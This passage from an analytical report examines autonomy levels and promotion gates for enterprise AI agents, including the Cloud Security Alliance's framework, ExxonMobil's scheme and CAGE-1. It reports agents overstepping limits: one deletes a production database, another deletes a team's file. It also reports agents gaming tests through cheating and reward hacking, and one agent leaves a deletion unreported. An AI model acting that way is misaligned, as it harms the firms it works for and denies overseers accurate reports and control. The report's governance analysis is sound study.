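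The forecast needs the same caution as the vendors' surveys. Gartner sells advice to both technology buyers and vendors, and it does not explain in its announcement how it arrived at the 40% or what criteria it used for the 130. The only survey it cites is a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees about how much their organisations had invested, not about cancellations. A cancellation also does not necessarily mean that an agent was unsafe, since the forecast includes projects cancelled because they cost too much. Despite the cancellations it predicted, Gartner forecast in the same announcement that agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions autonomously by 2028.

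The forecast's deadline, the end of 2027, is still a year away, and Gartner has not visibly changed the forecast. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), a Japanese article on a talk at a Gartner event in August 2026, still used the 40% figure. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* also says that fully autonomous agents are not ready for most enterprise uses.

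In May, Gartner (2026) predicted that 40% of enterprises would demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027 because of governance gaps they discovered only after incidents in production. The earlier forecast gave a similar figure for projects, but this one is for enterprises, and a firm may count if it demotes a single agent. As with EMA's 65%, the forecast could therefore come true even if nearly all agents kept their autonomy. A demotion can also be a sign of good control, like the rollbacks in Sinch's survey.

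## The Cloud Security Alliance's promotion gates for agents

Gartner predicts that enterprises will demote agents, which requires levels to demote them from. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) defines four such levels, with numerical conditions for moving up. The Alliance is a non-profit that publishes security guidance and runs an assurance programme for cloud services. Its framework, published on 2 February, applies "zero trust", a security approach in which no person or program gets access by default and checks continue after access begins.

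Josh Woodruff, founder and chief executive of MassiveScale.AI, wrote the framework. Anyone may use it for free, and his company offers implementation help, staff training and certification. In April, the Cloud Security Alliance's *CSAI Foundation Announces Key Milestones to Secure the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) announced an agreement to transfer stewardship of the framework to the Alliance's foundation, with Woodruff still leading development. In June, the Alliance released *Operationalizing the Agentic Control Plane* (2026) for open peer review. The paper builds the framework into the Alliance's wider plan for governing agents.

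### Four levels, from Intern to Principal

The levels have the titles of human jobs because Woodruff wants firms to think of agents as "digital employees" that earn responsibility.

| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Example | Minimum time before promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intern | Read data, analyse it and report; no changes to records and no messages | Watch continuously | Sorting security alerts | 2 weeks |
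| Junior | Recommend and prepare actions, and carry them out after approval | Approve every action | Preparing purchase orders | 4 weeks |
| Senior | Carry out permitted kinds of action, then notify someone; coordinate with other agents within limits | Read the notifications | Refunds within limits | 8 weeks |
| Principal | Act alone in an approved domain and pass unusual cases to people | Strategic oversight only | Responding to security incidents | Top level, with continuous validation |

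On the ladder of autonomy, a Junior agent is at "act after approval", a Senior agent at "act and report", and a Principal agent at "act alone within limits". A Principal agent may negotiate its limits within company policy and request temporary extra privileges. An agent could go from read-only access to working alone in 14 weeks, the sum of the minimum periods.

Job titles are easy to remember, but people can interpret them too loosely. A practitioner's explanation, *intern model of agent trust* (2026), describes Junior agents as able to "operate autonomously within well-understood workflows", but the framework itself requires a person to approve everything a Junior agent does. A firm that followed the practitioner's description would skip the stage at which people check each action.

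### The five gates

An agent must pass all five gates each time it moves up.

| Gate | To Junior | To Senior | To Principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: time at the previous level | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Performance: accuracy | No threshold | Over 95% | Over 99% |
| Performance: availability | Over 99% | Over 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Security validation | Vulnerability assessment and configuration audit | The same, plus a penetration test | The same as Senior, plus adversarial testing |
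| Business value | Success metrics, a baseline and stakeholder sign-off | The same, plus a calculation of return on investment | The same as Senior |
| Incident record | No critical incidents | No critical incidents; causes analysed and fixes verified | The same as Senior |
| Governance sign-off | Technical owner and business owner | The same, plus the security team | The same as Senior, plus the risk committee |

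A high return on investment therefore cannot make up for a failed security test, and any of the named approvers can stop a promotion by refusing to sign.

### Demotion and changes of model

The only demotion rule in the Alliance's February article is that any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal agent. *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions* (Woodruff, 2026), a follow-up to a security conference, applies automatic demotion to the whole framework and adds that firms can revoke autonomy "in seconds".

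RuleMesh's *AI agents don't earn trust. Their compliance infrastructure does* (2026) gives a fuller account of the rules. RuleMesh sells compliance software and has no affiliation with the Alliance. RuleMesh reports that a critical incident at any level returns an agent to the Intern level, and that three minor incidents in one evaluation period lower it by one level. A change to the underlying model resets the trust evaluation entirely.

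None of these accounts defines a critical, significant or minor incident, so a firm could decide after something goes wrong whether it was serious enough to count and who was at fault. Amazon attributed the Kiro outage to user error, and a firm that took the same view of a similar incident could record it against an engineer rather than the agent.

Demoting an agent limits its later actions but does not undo damage it has already caused. The framework requires a switch that stops an agent in under a second, but someone has to notice the problem first. According to RuleMesh, monitoring must raise an alert within 60 seconds of unusual behaviour. An alert could meet that limit and still come too late, since the agent that deleted PocketOS's database took only nine seconds to do it.

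### Thresholds and signatures

Of the five questions for an evidence bar, the framework does best on whether an agent loses autonomy after failing and worst on sample size. It sets numerical thresholds but no maximum rate of harmful actions. It also defines its main threshold for promotion to Senior in two ways. The gate requires accuracy above 95%, while the description of the Junior level requires that people accept more than 95% of the agent's recommendations.

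The acceptance rate is the weaker measure because it rises as reviewers tire. Suppose 10% of an agent's recommendations are wrong and reviewers never refuse a good one. A reviewer who catches half the errors accepts 95% of the recommendations, and the agent just misses promotion, but a reviewer who catches only a tenth accepts 99%, and the same agent passes. Claude Code, with its 97% approval rate, would also pass, although Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among its requests. The framework lists approval fatigue as a risk at the Junior level, but no gate measures how attentive reviewers are.

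The framework provides some independent checking, because a security team and a risk committee usually have less to gain from a quick promotion than the business owner does. However, it doesn't require an assessor from outside the firm, and none of the approvers represents the customers who may bear the loss. The Alliance already has a model for outside checks in STAR, its assurance programme for cloud companies. According to Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does*, companies assess themselves at STAR's Level 1 and need third-party certification or attestation at Level 2.

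The requirements rise with the agent's autonomy but not with the size of the possible loss. At the same autonomy level, an agent that reorders stationery and one that pays refunds face the same accuracy threshold and minimum period. The framework's core requirements include transaction limits, which let a firm cap the loss from each action. But if the firm raises its refund cap from $100 to $10,000, the accuracy threshold stays the same.

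### How many clean actions are enough

The incident gate requires a clean record over a number of weeks, and the strength of that evidence depends on how many actions the agent took. If each action has the same chance *p* of doing harm, and the actions are independent, the chance of *n* clean actions in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest harm rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a clean run only 5% of the time:

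(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower.

| Clean actions | Highest harm rate still plausible | Harmful actions a day at that rate, if the agent takes 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.6% | 60 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 5,600 (eight weeks at 100 a day) | 0.054% | About 5 |
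| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |
| 560,000 (eight weeks at 10,000 a day) | 0.0005% | About one every 19 days |

An agent with a record of 500 clean actions could still take 60 harmful actions a day once it is busy. Showing that the rate of harmful actions is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean actions. If one action turns out to be harmful, the requirement rises to about 47,000.

The eight-week minimum for Senior agents is therefore a stricter test for busy agents than for quiet ones. An agent that takes 20 actions a day completes 1,120 in that time. If it does harm once in every 1,000 actions on average, it still has a 33% chance of finishing with a clean record. To reach 30,000 actions in eight weeks, an agent would need to take about 536 a day. Woodruff could correct this by adding a minimum number of actions to each minimum period. RuleMesh describes the closest published rule, a baseline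 of seven days or 1,000 operations, but that baseline is meant to establish what normal behaviour looks like.

The accuracy thresholds need much smaller samples. Sixty correct recommendations in a row are enough to show accuracy above 95%, and 300 are enough for 99%. But an agent that is 99% accurate and takes 10,000 actions a day makes 100 mistakes a day. If one in 100 of those mistakes does harm, the agent takes one harmful action a day, and if one in five does, it takes 20. The framework doesn't require firms to measure the share of mistakes that do harm.

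The evidence is especially weak for promotion from Junior to Senior, which removes approval before each action. While a reviewer must approve each action, a clean record shows only that the agent and its reviewer together did no harm. Suppose a Junior agent proposes 2,000 actions in four weeks and four of them are dangerous. If the reviewer stops all four, the agent has no critical incidents and an acceptance rate of 99.8%. After promotion it would carry out about one dangerous action a week. Firms could avoid this by counting every dangerous proposal as a failure, even if the reviewer stopped it.

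### Why a clean record can mislead

The rule of three assumes that somebody notices every harmful action. If people notice only a tenth of them, the limit becomes 30/*n*, and 30,000 apparently clean actions show only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. People learn of a Senior agent's errors from notifications that someone has to read, from customers' complaints, or from monitoring that may have been set up to catch different errors.

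Rare but very large losses are even harder to rule out. If one action in 100,000 costs $5 million, the average loss is $50 per action, ten times the figure in the earlier approval calculation. Yet an agent with that fault has a 74% chance of completing 30,000 actions without the fault appearing. Ruling it out would take 300,000 clean actions, or more than eight years at 100 a day. For losses of this size, transaction limits and tested backups are more practical than waiting for a long enough clean record.

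Counting minor incidents can warn a firm about an agent sooner than waiting for a critical one, because minor incidents are more common. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. A language model rated about 79% of the incidents negligible or minor and 3.4% severe. The reports are unverified, and people may be more likely to report dramatic failures, but on these figures there are about 30 reported incidents for every severe one. The rule of three minor incidents that RuleMesh describes is therefore useful, although it too depends on volume. The agent loses a level whether the three incidents occur in 560,000 actions, which would be an excellent record, or in 1,120, which would be worrying.

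Actions are often not independent either. Suppose an agent takes 30,000 actions in 300 sessions and, once it misunderstands a task, gets the rest of the session wrong. Its record is then closer to 300 trials than to 30,000, and a record with no errors shows only that fewer than one session in 100 goes wrong.

One agent's errors can also spread to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The experiments used 20,111 agents on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat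 even when it was labelled as rejected.

These percentages come from tasks with a check that agents could fool, so they will not carry over directly to a refund desk. But they show that an agent's record in one setting can be a very poor predictor of how it will perform in another. The framework makes this more likely because it lets agents coordinate with other agents only from the Senior level. An agent can therefore earn promotion by working alone and then start work in conditions its record does not cover.

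A quiet few weeks may also not include any attacks. The framework requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal, although Senior agents already act without approval. Invicti's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) describes an agent that has the correct permissions but uses faulty software. The agent changes an account number in a request, and a flawed interface returns another customer's data. A penetration test limited to the agent could miss this fault. Invicti sells security testing, so it benefits from the argument that governance alone is not enough, but the example is sound.

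### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

A clean record also applies only to the model that earned it. In December 2026, the AI safety and security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests, which shows that cheating rates differ greatly between models. The tracker reports the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also uses figures from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) and a Ukrainian report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

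| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times, according to Faisal. In one example, an agent had to free space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. A company's agent could plausibly do the same, though using a different model might make this much less likely.

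Changing an agent's model can matter a great deal, even when both models come from the same supplier. A firm that moved an agent from Gemini 4 Neon to Gemini 4 Hydrogen would be switching to a model that cheated more than twice as often in these tests. If the agent had earned Senior status on Neon, its record would be weak evidence of how it would behave on Hydrogen.

The percentages don't measure how often agents cause harm in real offices, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios and a run with a cheat in it may do no damage. The company keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, which makes the results harder to game but also harder for outsiders to examine. It also has an interest in showing that models differ, because that makes its testing more valuable to buyers. But every model faced the same scenarios, so the choice of scenarios alone can't explain a spread as wide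 as 0.8% to 62.8%.

The inference in the title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) gives a firm good reason to keep a model away from payments if it cheats when little is at stake. InternetUA mentions supporting research by Anthropic, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A low cheating rate is weaker evidence that a model is safe. Even if a model never cheated in 500 runs, its true cheating rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6%, and that limit would apply only to tasks like those in the test.

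The rule that a new model resets an agent's trust evaluation is therefore right in principle, but it causes long delays. If the reset sends the agent back to Intern, the climb to Principal takes at least another 14 weeks, so a firm that changed models every three months would never have a Principal agent. RuleMesh does not specify whether the agent returns to Intern or only restarts the clock at its current level, which would set a Senior agent back eight weeks. Either version gives a firm under pressure a reason to classify an update as too small to trigger a reset.

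It also gives firms a reason to keep an old model, which may be more dangerous than switching. An agent running on Gemini 3.8 Flash would lose its record if it moved to Gemini 4 Neon, although Neon cheated about an eighth as often. A firm could shorten the delay by giving the new model thousands of recorded tasks, without letting it act, and comparing its choices with the old model's. That would reveal many differences in a few days, but it wouldn't show how other systems or people would have reacted to the new choices.

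### Faster approval as a selling point

Parts of the framework could restrain a firm in a hurry. It allows a firm to withdraw an agent's autonomy, whereas many firms remove an approval step and never review that decision. It also records who approved a promotion, which gives an engineer who expects to sign a reason to read the permissions first. Amazon has not published who gave Kiro's operator such a broad role, but under this framework a technical owner, a business owner and the security team would all have had to approve an agent that could act without a person's consent.

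The framework's emphasis on containment is also sensible. Woodruff reports that Apostol Vassilev, of the American standards agency NIST, presented a mathematical result that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. If prevention will sometimes fail, a firm needs to limit the damage and have a quick way to reduce an agent's authority. The framework requires both, along with rollback where possible.

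One reason to see the promotion gates as a respectable way to deploy faster is how Woodruff presents them. In the February article's section for executives, Woodruff writes that the question is no longer whether to adopt AI but how much autonomy to grant and "how quickly". Woodruff also promises control "without slowing delivery", with oversight as "an accelerator rather than a bottleneck". The April follow-up claims, without citing evidence, that the companies deploying agents fastest have the strongest governance.

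He also supports the pitch with a doubtful statistic. According to surveys he cites, 79% of organisations use agents, and 86% of agents went into use without security approval. He derives a "65-point governance gap" from these figures, apparently by subtracting the 14% of agents that had approval from the 79% of organisations that use agents. The result has no clear meaning because it subtracts a share of agents from a share of organisations.

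The business value gate is harder to judge because it can either restrain or encourage promotion. It makes sense to block promotion of a useless agent, since extra autonomy would add risk without benefit. All five gates are compulsory, so a large return does not formally excuse a poor incident record. But the return-on-investment calculation shows how much money the company would forgo by refusing promotion, and no gate requires an equivalent figure for the expected loss. A risk committee might see that promotion would save $400,000 a year and that the agent had "zero critical incidents" in 1,120 actions. If the rate of harmful actions were at its upper limit of 0.27%, an agent taking 20 actions a day could do harm about 20 times a year. If each harmful action cost $50,000, the annual loss would be $1 million. Requiring that calculation alongside the return would make the gate a much better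 check on hasty promotions.

### Adopters, and the absence of refusals

Software makers have adopted the framework more visibly than the firms that would use its gates have. Woodruff reports two independent implementations within 30 days of publication. Berlin AI Labs said its reference implementation had 12 deployed services, and a Microsoft team built a toolkit for governing agents. In a test of Microsoft's toolkit, 11 agents generated more than 7,000 governance decisions in 11 days, each in under a millisecond. Woodruff does not report how many of these decisions were correct.

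Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) acknowledges that it is the company's own evaluation, not an audit. Its summary counts 18 of the framework's 25 required controls as fully met and seven as partly met, although its detailed list shows 19 and six. Two of the gaps matter for promotion. The toolkit has no single mechanism to coordinate a demotion across its kinds of permission, and it keeps its baseline of an agent's normal behaviour only in memory, so the baseline may be lost between sessions. The assessment covers the software's controls and does not show that any agent passed or failed a promotion gate.

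Other suppliers use the framework to describe their products. MolTrust has announced that it is on the framework's list of adopters, and Gamut's *Agentic Trust Framework (ATF)* uses the same four levels and adds a trust score that agents need for promotion. Such products may help firms enforce limits, but a supplier's adoption of the framework is not evidence that its customers refuse to promote unsafe agents.

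The Alliance's article describes one deployment, at an unnamed healthcare IT team that had had a near miss with an automated workflow. The team's agent spent two weeks as an Intern and then moved to Junior. After about a month, people were approving more than 95% of its recommendations without changes. The team measured incident rates and review effort, but the article doesn't include those results or the number of recommendations. It credits the framework with faster work and lower risk, but doesn't report whether the agent moved on to Senior, where it would have acted without prior human approval.

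No firm appears to have publicly reported refusing to promote an agent under the framework, or demoting one, although some may have done so privately. It is also unknown whether two assessors would give the same agent the same level. *AgentStripes* (2026) reviewed maturity models for AI agents and found none with reported reliability for its level assignments.

The CSAI Foundation could collect this evidence without naming the firms. It could ask adopters how many promotions they considered and refused, which gate stopped each one, how many actions were on record at the time, and how many promoted agents they later demoted. If nearly every agent moved up as soon as its minimum period ended, the gates would in practice be only a waiting period.

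## Autonomy levels proposed by researchers and by one large company

The Cloud Security Alliance's gates include numerical thresholds that an agent must meet. Many schemes with similar levels have no such thresholds. They describe what an agent does at each level, which gives engineers and lawyers a common vocabulary, but an agent can move up without anyone producing evidence. Three papers show how much these schemes differ: an essay by university researchers, a framework by staff of the oil company ExxonMobil, and an independent report by a single author.

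### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user, who may be a person or another agent. They argue that developers can choose the level of autonomy regardless of the agent's abilities. They illustrate this with a user who wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy, keeping the model, tools and computer the same and changing only the user's role.

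| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work; the agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and work; the user can edit the agent's plan and take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for direction; the user can comment but not take control |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone, stopping for login details, consequential actions or obstacles it cannot get past |
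| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything; the user can read the log or switch it off |

The levels describe the working relationship well, but they are only a rough guide to risk. A refund agent that needs approval for payments above $100 and one that needs it only above $50,000 could both be at level 4. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from what an agent's tools let it do. For example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator can run unattended without much danger.

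*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the scale to 30 widely used agents. One product can span several levels. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, are at levels 1 to 3 while a customer sets them up, but at level 5 when a change in the data starts them automatically. Their actions require approval by default, but agents started by a data change can run in the background without it.

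### Certificates of autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. This body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company. Other developers and agents could read the certificate before working with the certified agent.

To get a certificate, a developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", in which the developer would have to show that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, in which engineers set out objectives, arguments and evidence to show that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would run its own private tests, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case.

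An autonomy certificate is evidence of how much an agent involves its user, not of how often it does harm. For example, a level 4 certificate could confirm that a refund agent still asks before making large payments, but it would not show what share of its unreviewed refunds were wrong.

The design also makes a higher level easier for a developer to justify than a lower one, because an agent that never exceeds level 3 never exceeds level 4 either. A ceiling of level 5 rules out nothing. Feng and colleagues suggest that evaluators could examine long-term planning more rigorously in agents at levels 4 and 5, but they do not set a standard for passing.

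Feng and colleagues propose to measure an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator first gives the agent a set of tasks without help. If it completes a target share of them, it is at level 5. Otherwise the evaluator repeats the tasks, first responding to requests for approval, then also giving advice, and so on until the agent reaches the target. With a target of 90%, an agent that completes 60% of the tasks alone and 92% with approvals is at level 4. But the agent may have completed only 60% alone because it stopped to ask before risky steps, or because it was not good enough to finish the rest. The test therefore mixes design with capability, which Feng and colleagues set out to separate.

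The proposal does better on independence and renewal. A third party issues the certificate, rather than the developer or the firm using the agent, although a company that charged developers for certificates would have a reason to please them. A change of model, tools or operating environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer must then apply again, but minor updates get a faster review. Feng and colleagues give no rule for withdrawing a certificate after an incident.

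### Capability and permission at ExxonMobil

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, rate an agent separately on what it can do and what a company allows it to do. All six authors work for ExxonMobil, which already had a review process for AI projects, with a risk questionnaire and trained advisers, but no clear way to decide how much autonomy an agent should have.

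| Level | What the agent can do (C) | What the agent may do (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognise patterns and return results | Carry out one small task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason and help people decide | Give advice, which people act on |
| 3 | Plan and use tools for a defined task | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to reverse the action or another safeguard |
| 4 | Complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with no approval of individual steps |
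| 5 | Run and adapt a whole operation | Make and carry out decisions within company policy, without routine intervention |

An agent's capability rating limits its permission level, so a C4 agent can have permission up to A4. Reviewers then use the company's questionnaire to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and lower the permission until it is. If the risk is still too high at A1, the project needs a redesign before anyone can deploy it.

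One of ExxonMobil's own systems, for example, repairs gaps in a data platform that takes in live sensor readings from drilling. When an employee asks it to find and fix gaps, a coordinating agent has one agent locate the gap, another read the logs for the cause, and a third start a job that fills in the missing data. Zheng and colleagues rate each of these agents C3 but the whole system C4, because together the agents turn a general goal into a sequence of steps.

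A C4 system could have A4 permission and repair data unsupervised. ExxonMobil decided against this because a badly chosen repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data, lower the data's quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing power. It chose A3, where a supervisor approves consequential repairs and can reverse them. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 justified because staff can check the results independently, each agent reasons in only three or four steps, and the repairs are reversible. They add that A2, where the system recommends repairs and people carry them out, would also work.

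The decision is sensible, but two of the reasons for it are in tension. If a repair can damage data without anyone noticing, being able to reverse it helps only once someone finds the damage. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether an action needs approval, which is a decision about oversight, from whether anyone can undo it, which depends on the action itself and not on a supervisor's approval.

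Zheng and colleagues are vaguer about how an agent gains permission. They say a firm may move the system from A2 to A3 as "infrastructure matures and operational confidence grows", and back to A2 if conditions change. They don't specify a number of successful repairs, an error rate or a minimum period, so a manager in a hurry can feel confident without any of these. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that evidence of good analysis does not show that an agent can act alone, so good advice at A2 may not justify a move to A3.

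ExxonMobil was stricter with a second system, which helps engineers at oil and gas wells interpret about 20,000 field reports a year. The system has C3 capability, but the company limits it to advice (A2). Nobody can verify its answers against an outside source, and a wrong choice of equipment is largely irreversible once the equipment is down a well. Zheng and colleagues rely on a human reviewer to catch bad recommendations. Engineers choosing equipment probably take more care than Anthropic's paid testers, who approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, but ExxonMobil should still measure how many bad recommendations its engineers catch.

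ExxonMobil's table sets a fixed ceiling, so a C2 agent can never go beyond advice. Feng and colleagues, by contrast, would let an agent with modest abilities work unattended on simple, well-defined tasks. Zheng and colleagues also write that a less capable system may have more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with their own table. Feng and colleagues seem to be right about tightly capped work, such as refunds by an agent that can never pay out more than $100.

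Zheng and colleagues want different reviewers to reach the same rating, but leave studying how much ratings vary to later work. They do not publish the questionnaire or define acceptable risk, and they hope the framework will help organisations "move faster and safer". In both examples, though, ExxonMobil granted less autonomy than the technology allowed. That is better evidence of restraint than anything adopters of the Cloud Security Alliance's framework have published. But ExxonMobil's own staff chose the examples, and in other cases the reviewers may have given a business unit all the autonomy it wanted.

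### What CAGE-1 accepts as evidence

*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) ties greater autonomy to proof that a firm's controls work. Agents stay in a sandbox at level 0, can retrieve and summarise information at level 1, prepare actions for approval at level 2, take limited actions alone at level 3, and run approved workflows under continuous monitoring at level 4. High-risk agents should undergo a formal evaluation and a review of the evidence before deployment at level 3 or 4, where each action no longer needs approval.

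The evaluation scores 12 areas, including authority, tool safety, human oversight and behaviour when something goes wrong. These scores are separate from the agent's level.

| Score | State of the control |
|---|---|
| 0 | Absent or unknown |
| 1 | People handle it manually |
| 2 | The firm has written rules |
| 3 | Software enforces the rules as the agent works |
| 4 | The firm also monitors enforcement, keeps evidence and can replay decisions |

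An agent should score 3 or 4 in the high-risk areas before it goes into production. A written policy scores only a 2, so many firms that said in surveys that they had a governance framework might fail.

Sure lists 12 kinds of evidence. Some set out limits, such as a table of who may authorise what and a register of the tools the agent may use. Others record tests with out-of-date information, missing approvals or hostile instructions. The most distinctive is a receipt, written before an action takes effect, that shows which conditions the system checked and what it decided.

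In one invented case, an employee asks a finance agent to pay a supplier $75,000. The employee may request payments, but any payment above $50,000 needs a finance approver. The agent may prepare the payment, but the system must hold it and write a receipt recording the employee's authority, the policy version, the condition that failed and the time. The evaluator then adds the approval and repeats the request, which should now go through. Without the second run, a system that blocked every payment would pass the test.

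This is good evidence about one control, but it would not reveal an agent that splits the bill into two payments of $37,500, each under the limit, unless the evaluator tested for that. Sure sets no minimum number of scenarios and no maximum rate of harmful actions, so a firm could pass its agent after ten easy tests. By the 3/*n* rule, a failure rate of 1% would still be plausible even after 300 tests without a failure.

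CAGE-1 does not require the evaluator to be independent of the business unit. A firm can restrict or reject an agent after an evaluation, and level 4 agents need periodic reviews, but no incident triggers an automatic demotion. The suggested adoption timetable ends with a deployment decision by day 90. The decision may be a refusal, but a firm under pressure could easily treat day 90 as a launch date.

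### Describing levels and requiring evidence

| Scheme | What moves an agent up | Who measures | What moves it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | A certificate for a higher level | An outside issuer | A change to the agent or its environment can end the certificate |
| Zheng and colleagues | A judgement that the risk is acceptable | The company's own reviewers | A judgement that conditions have changed |
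| Sure | Scores of 3 or 4 in high-risk areas, with records to support them | An evaluator, who need not be independent | A decision to restrict the agent |

A scheme requires evidence if some result would stop an agent from moving to a higher autonomy level. The five user roles on their own don't require evidence, because they only describe how people and agents work together. ExxonMobil's process can block a promotion, but reviewers decide case by case how much evidence is enough. CAGE-1 comes closest to setting an evidence standard because missing records are a reason to refuse a promotion, but it tests a firm's controls, not how often the agent does harm.

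Other recent schemes divide in the same way. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) has four stages and makes progress depend on "demonstrated reliability", without specifying how much is required. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (deVadoss, 2026) has five levels and requires each agent's design record to include test results and acceptance thresholds, but lets the firm set the thresholds.

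Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, point out that most taxonomies describe levels without setting conditions for moving between them. They work for Pheo, which developed the system they describe, and they give a formula. The system divides an agent's work on one skill into equal batches and calculates the share of outputs that a person had to correct, *ρ*. To move up, the agent must meet both of these conditions:

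*ρ*(latest batch) < *ρ*(three batches earlier)

*ρ*(latest batch) ≤ a fixed limit

A person must also authorise the promotion, and any automatic quality score must be high enough. If the correction rate later rises above a second limit, the system demotes the agent automatically. With batches of 100 outputs and a limit of 5%, an agent whose corrections fell from 12 to 4 would qualify. The first condition needs an exception for an agent that needed no corrections in either batch, which would otherwise fail because its correction rate did not fall.

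Weber and Taneja do not give values for the batch size or the limits, and their pilot did not test any promotions. They recognise that a low correction rate may mean the reviewers have stopped checking, and recommend planting test cases to find out.

Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, would require more test scenarios and a higher pass mark before deployment at each higher level of autonomy. They describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that processed 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list, because a faulty setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. Testing exposed the fault while the bank was running the agent in "shadow mode", alongside its normal process. In their wider pilot, however, the scenarios covered only 48.3% of the regulatory requirements, so an agent could pass every scenario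 and still break an untested rule.

*Soei* (2026) lets an agent merge and deploy code unattended only if everything the agent produces has a signed record of origin. The agent automatically loses that autonomy if its results later get worse, for example after a model upgrade.

Some firms may already use such thresholds without publishing the numbers. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network faults at a major cloud provider. Malik works on Microsoft's Azure network. To gain autonomy, an agent must stay above thresholds on five measures, including how often people override it and how often the system has to reverse its actions. If it fails too often on one kind of fault, it automatically loses autonomy for that kind. Malik does not give the thresholds, so outsiders cannot judge how strict they are.

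### Thirty-five deployments in the lowest band

The scoring method in *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) builds in this mistake. The paper rated 35 companies' agent deployments based on published case studies, engineering blogs, conference talks and job advertisements, and all 35 fell in the lowest of five bands.

The framework has four layers of control, covering individual agents, groups of interacting agents, human oversight and day-to-day operations. Each layer gets a score from 0 to 1. A deployment earns 0.25 if there is published evidence that it uses at least a quarter of the types of control listed for that layer. If there is no evidence of a control, the control counts as absent. The overall score is

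score = 0.6 × the lowest layer score + 0.4 × the average of all four

Any score below 0.25 is in the lowest band. None of the 35 deployments had published evidence of controls on groups of agents, so the lowest layer score was always zero. The first row of the table shows the most common result, and the other two rows are hypothetical.

| Deployment | Individual agents | Groups of agents | Human oversight | Operations | Overall | Band |
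|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 of the 35 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.075 | Lowest |
| The same, with some evidence on groups | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Second lowest |
| Strong elsewhere, with nothing published on groups | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.225 | Lowest |

A layer score of 0.75 requires every listed type of control, on every agent, with annual drills where possible. A firm could meet that standard in three layers and still be in the lowest band because it had published nothing about the fourth. Yet 30 of the 35 deployments needed evidence of only two of the eight types of control on groups to move up a band. If a firm already had those controls, it could move up by describing them in a blog post, without making its agents any safer.

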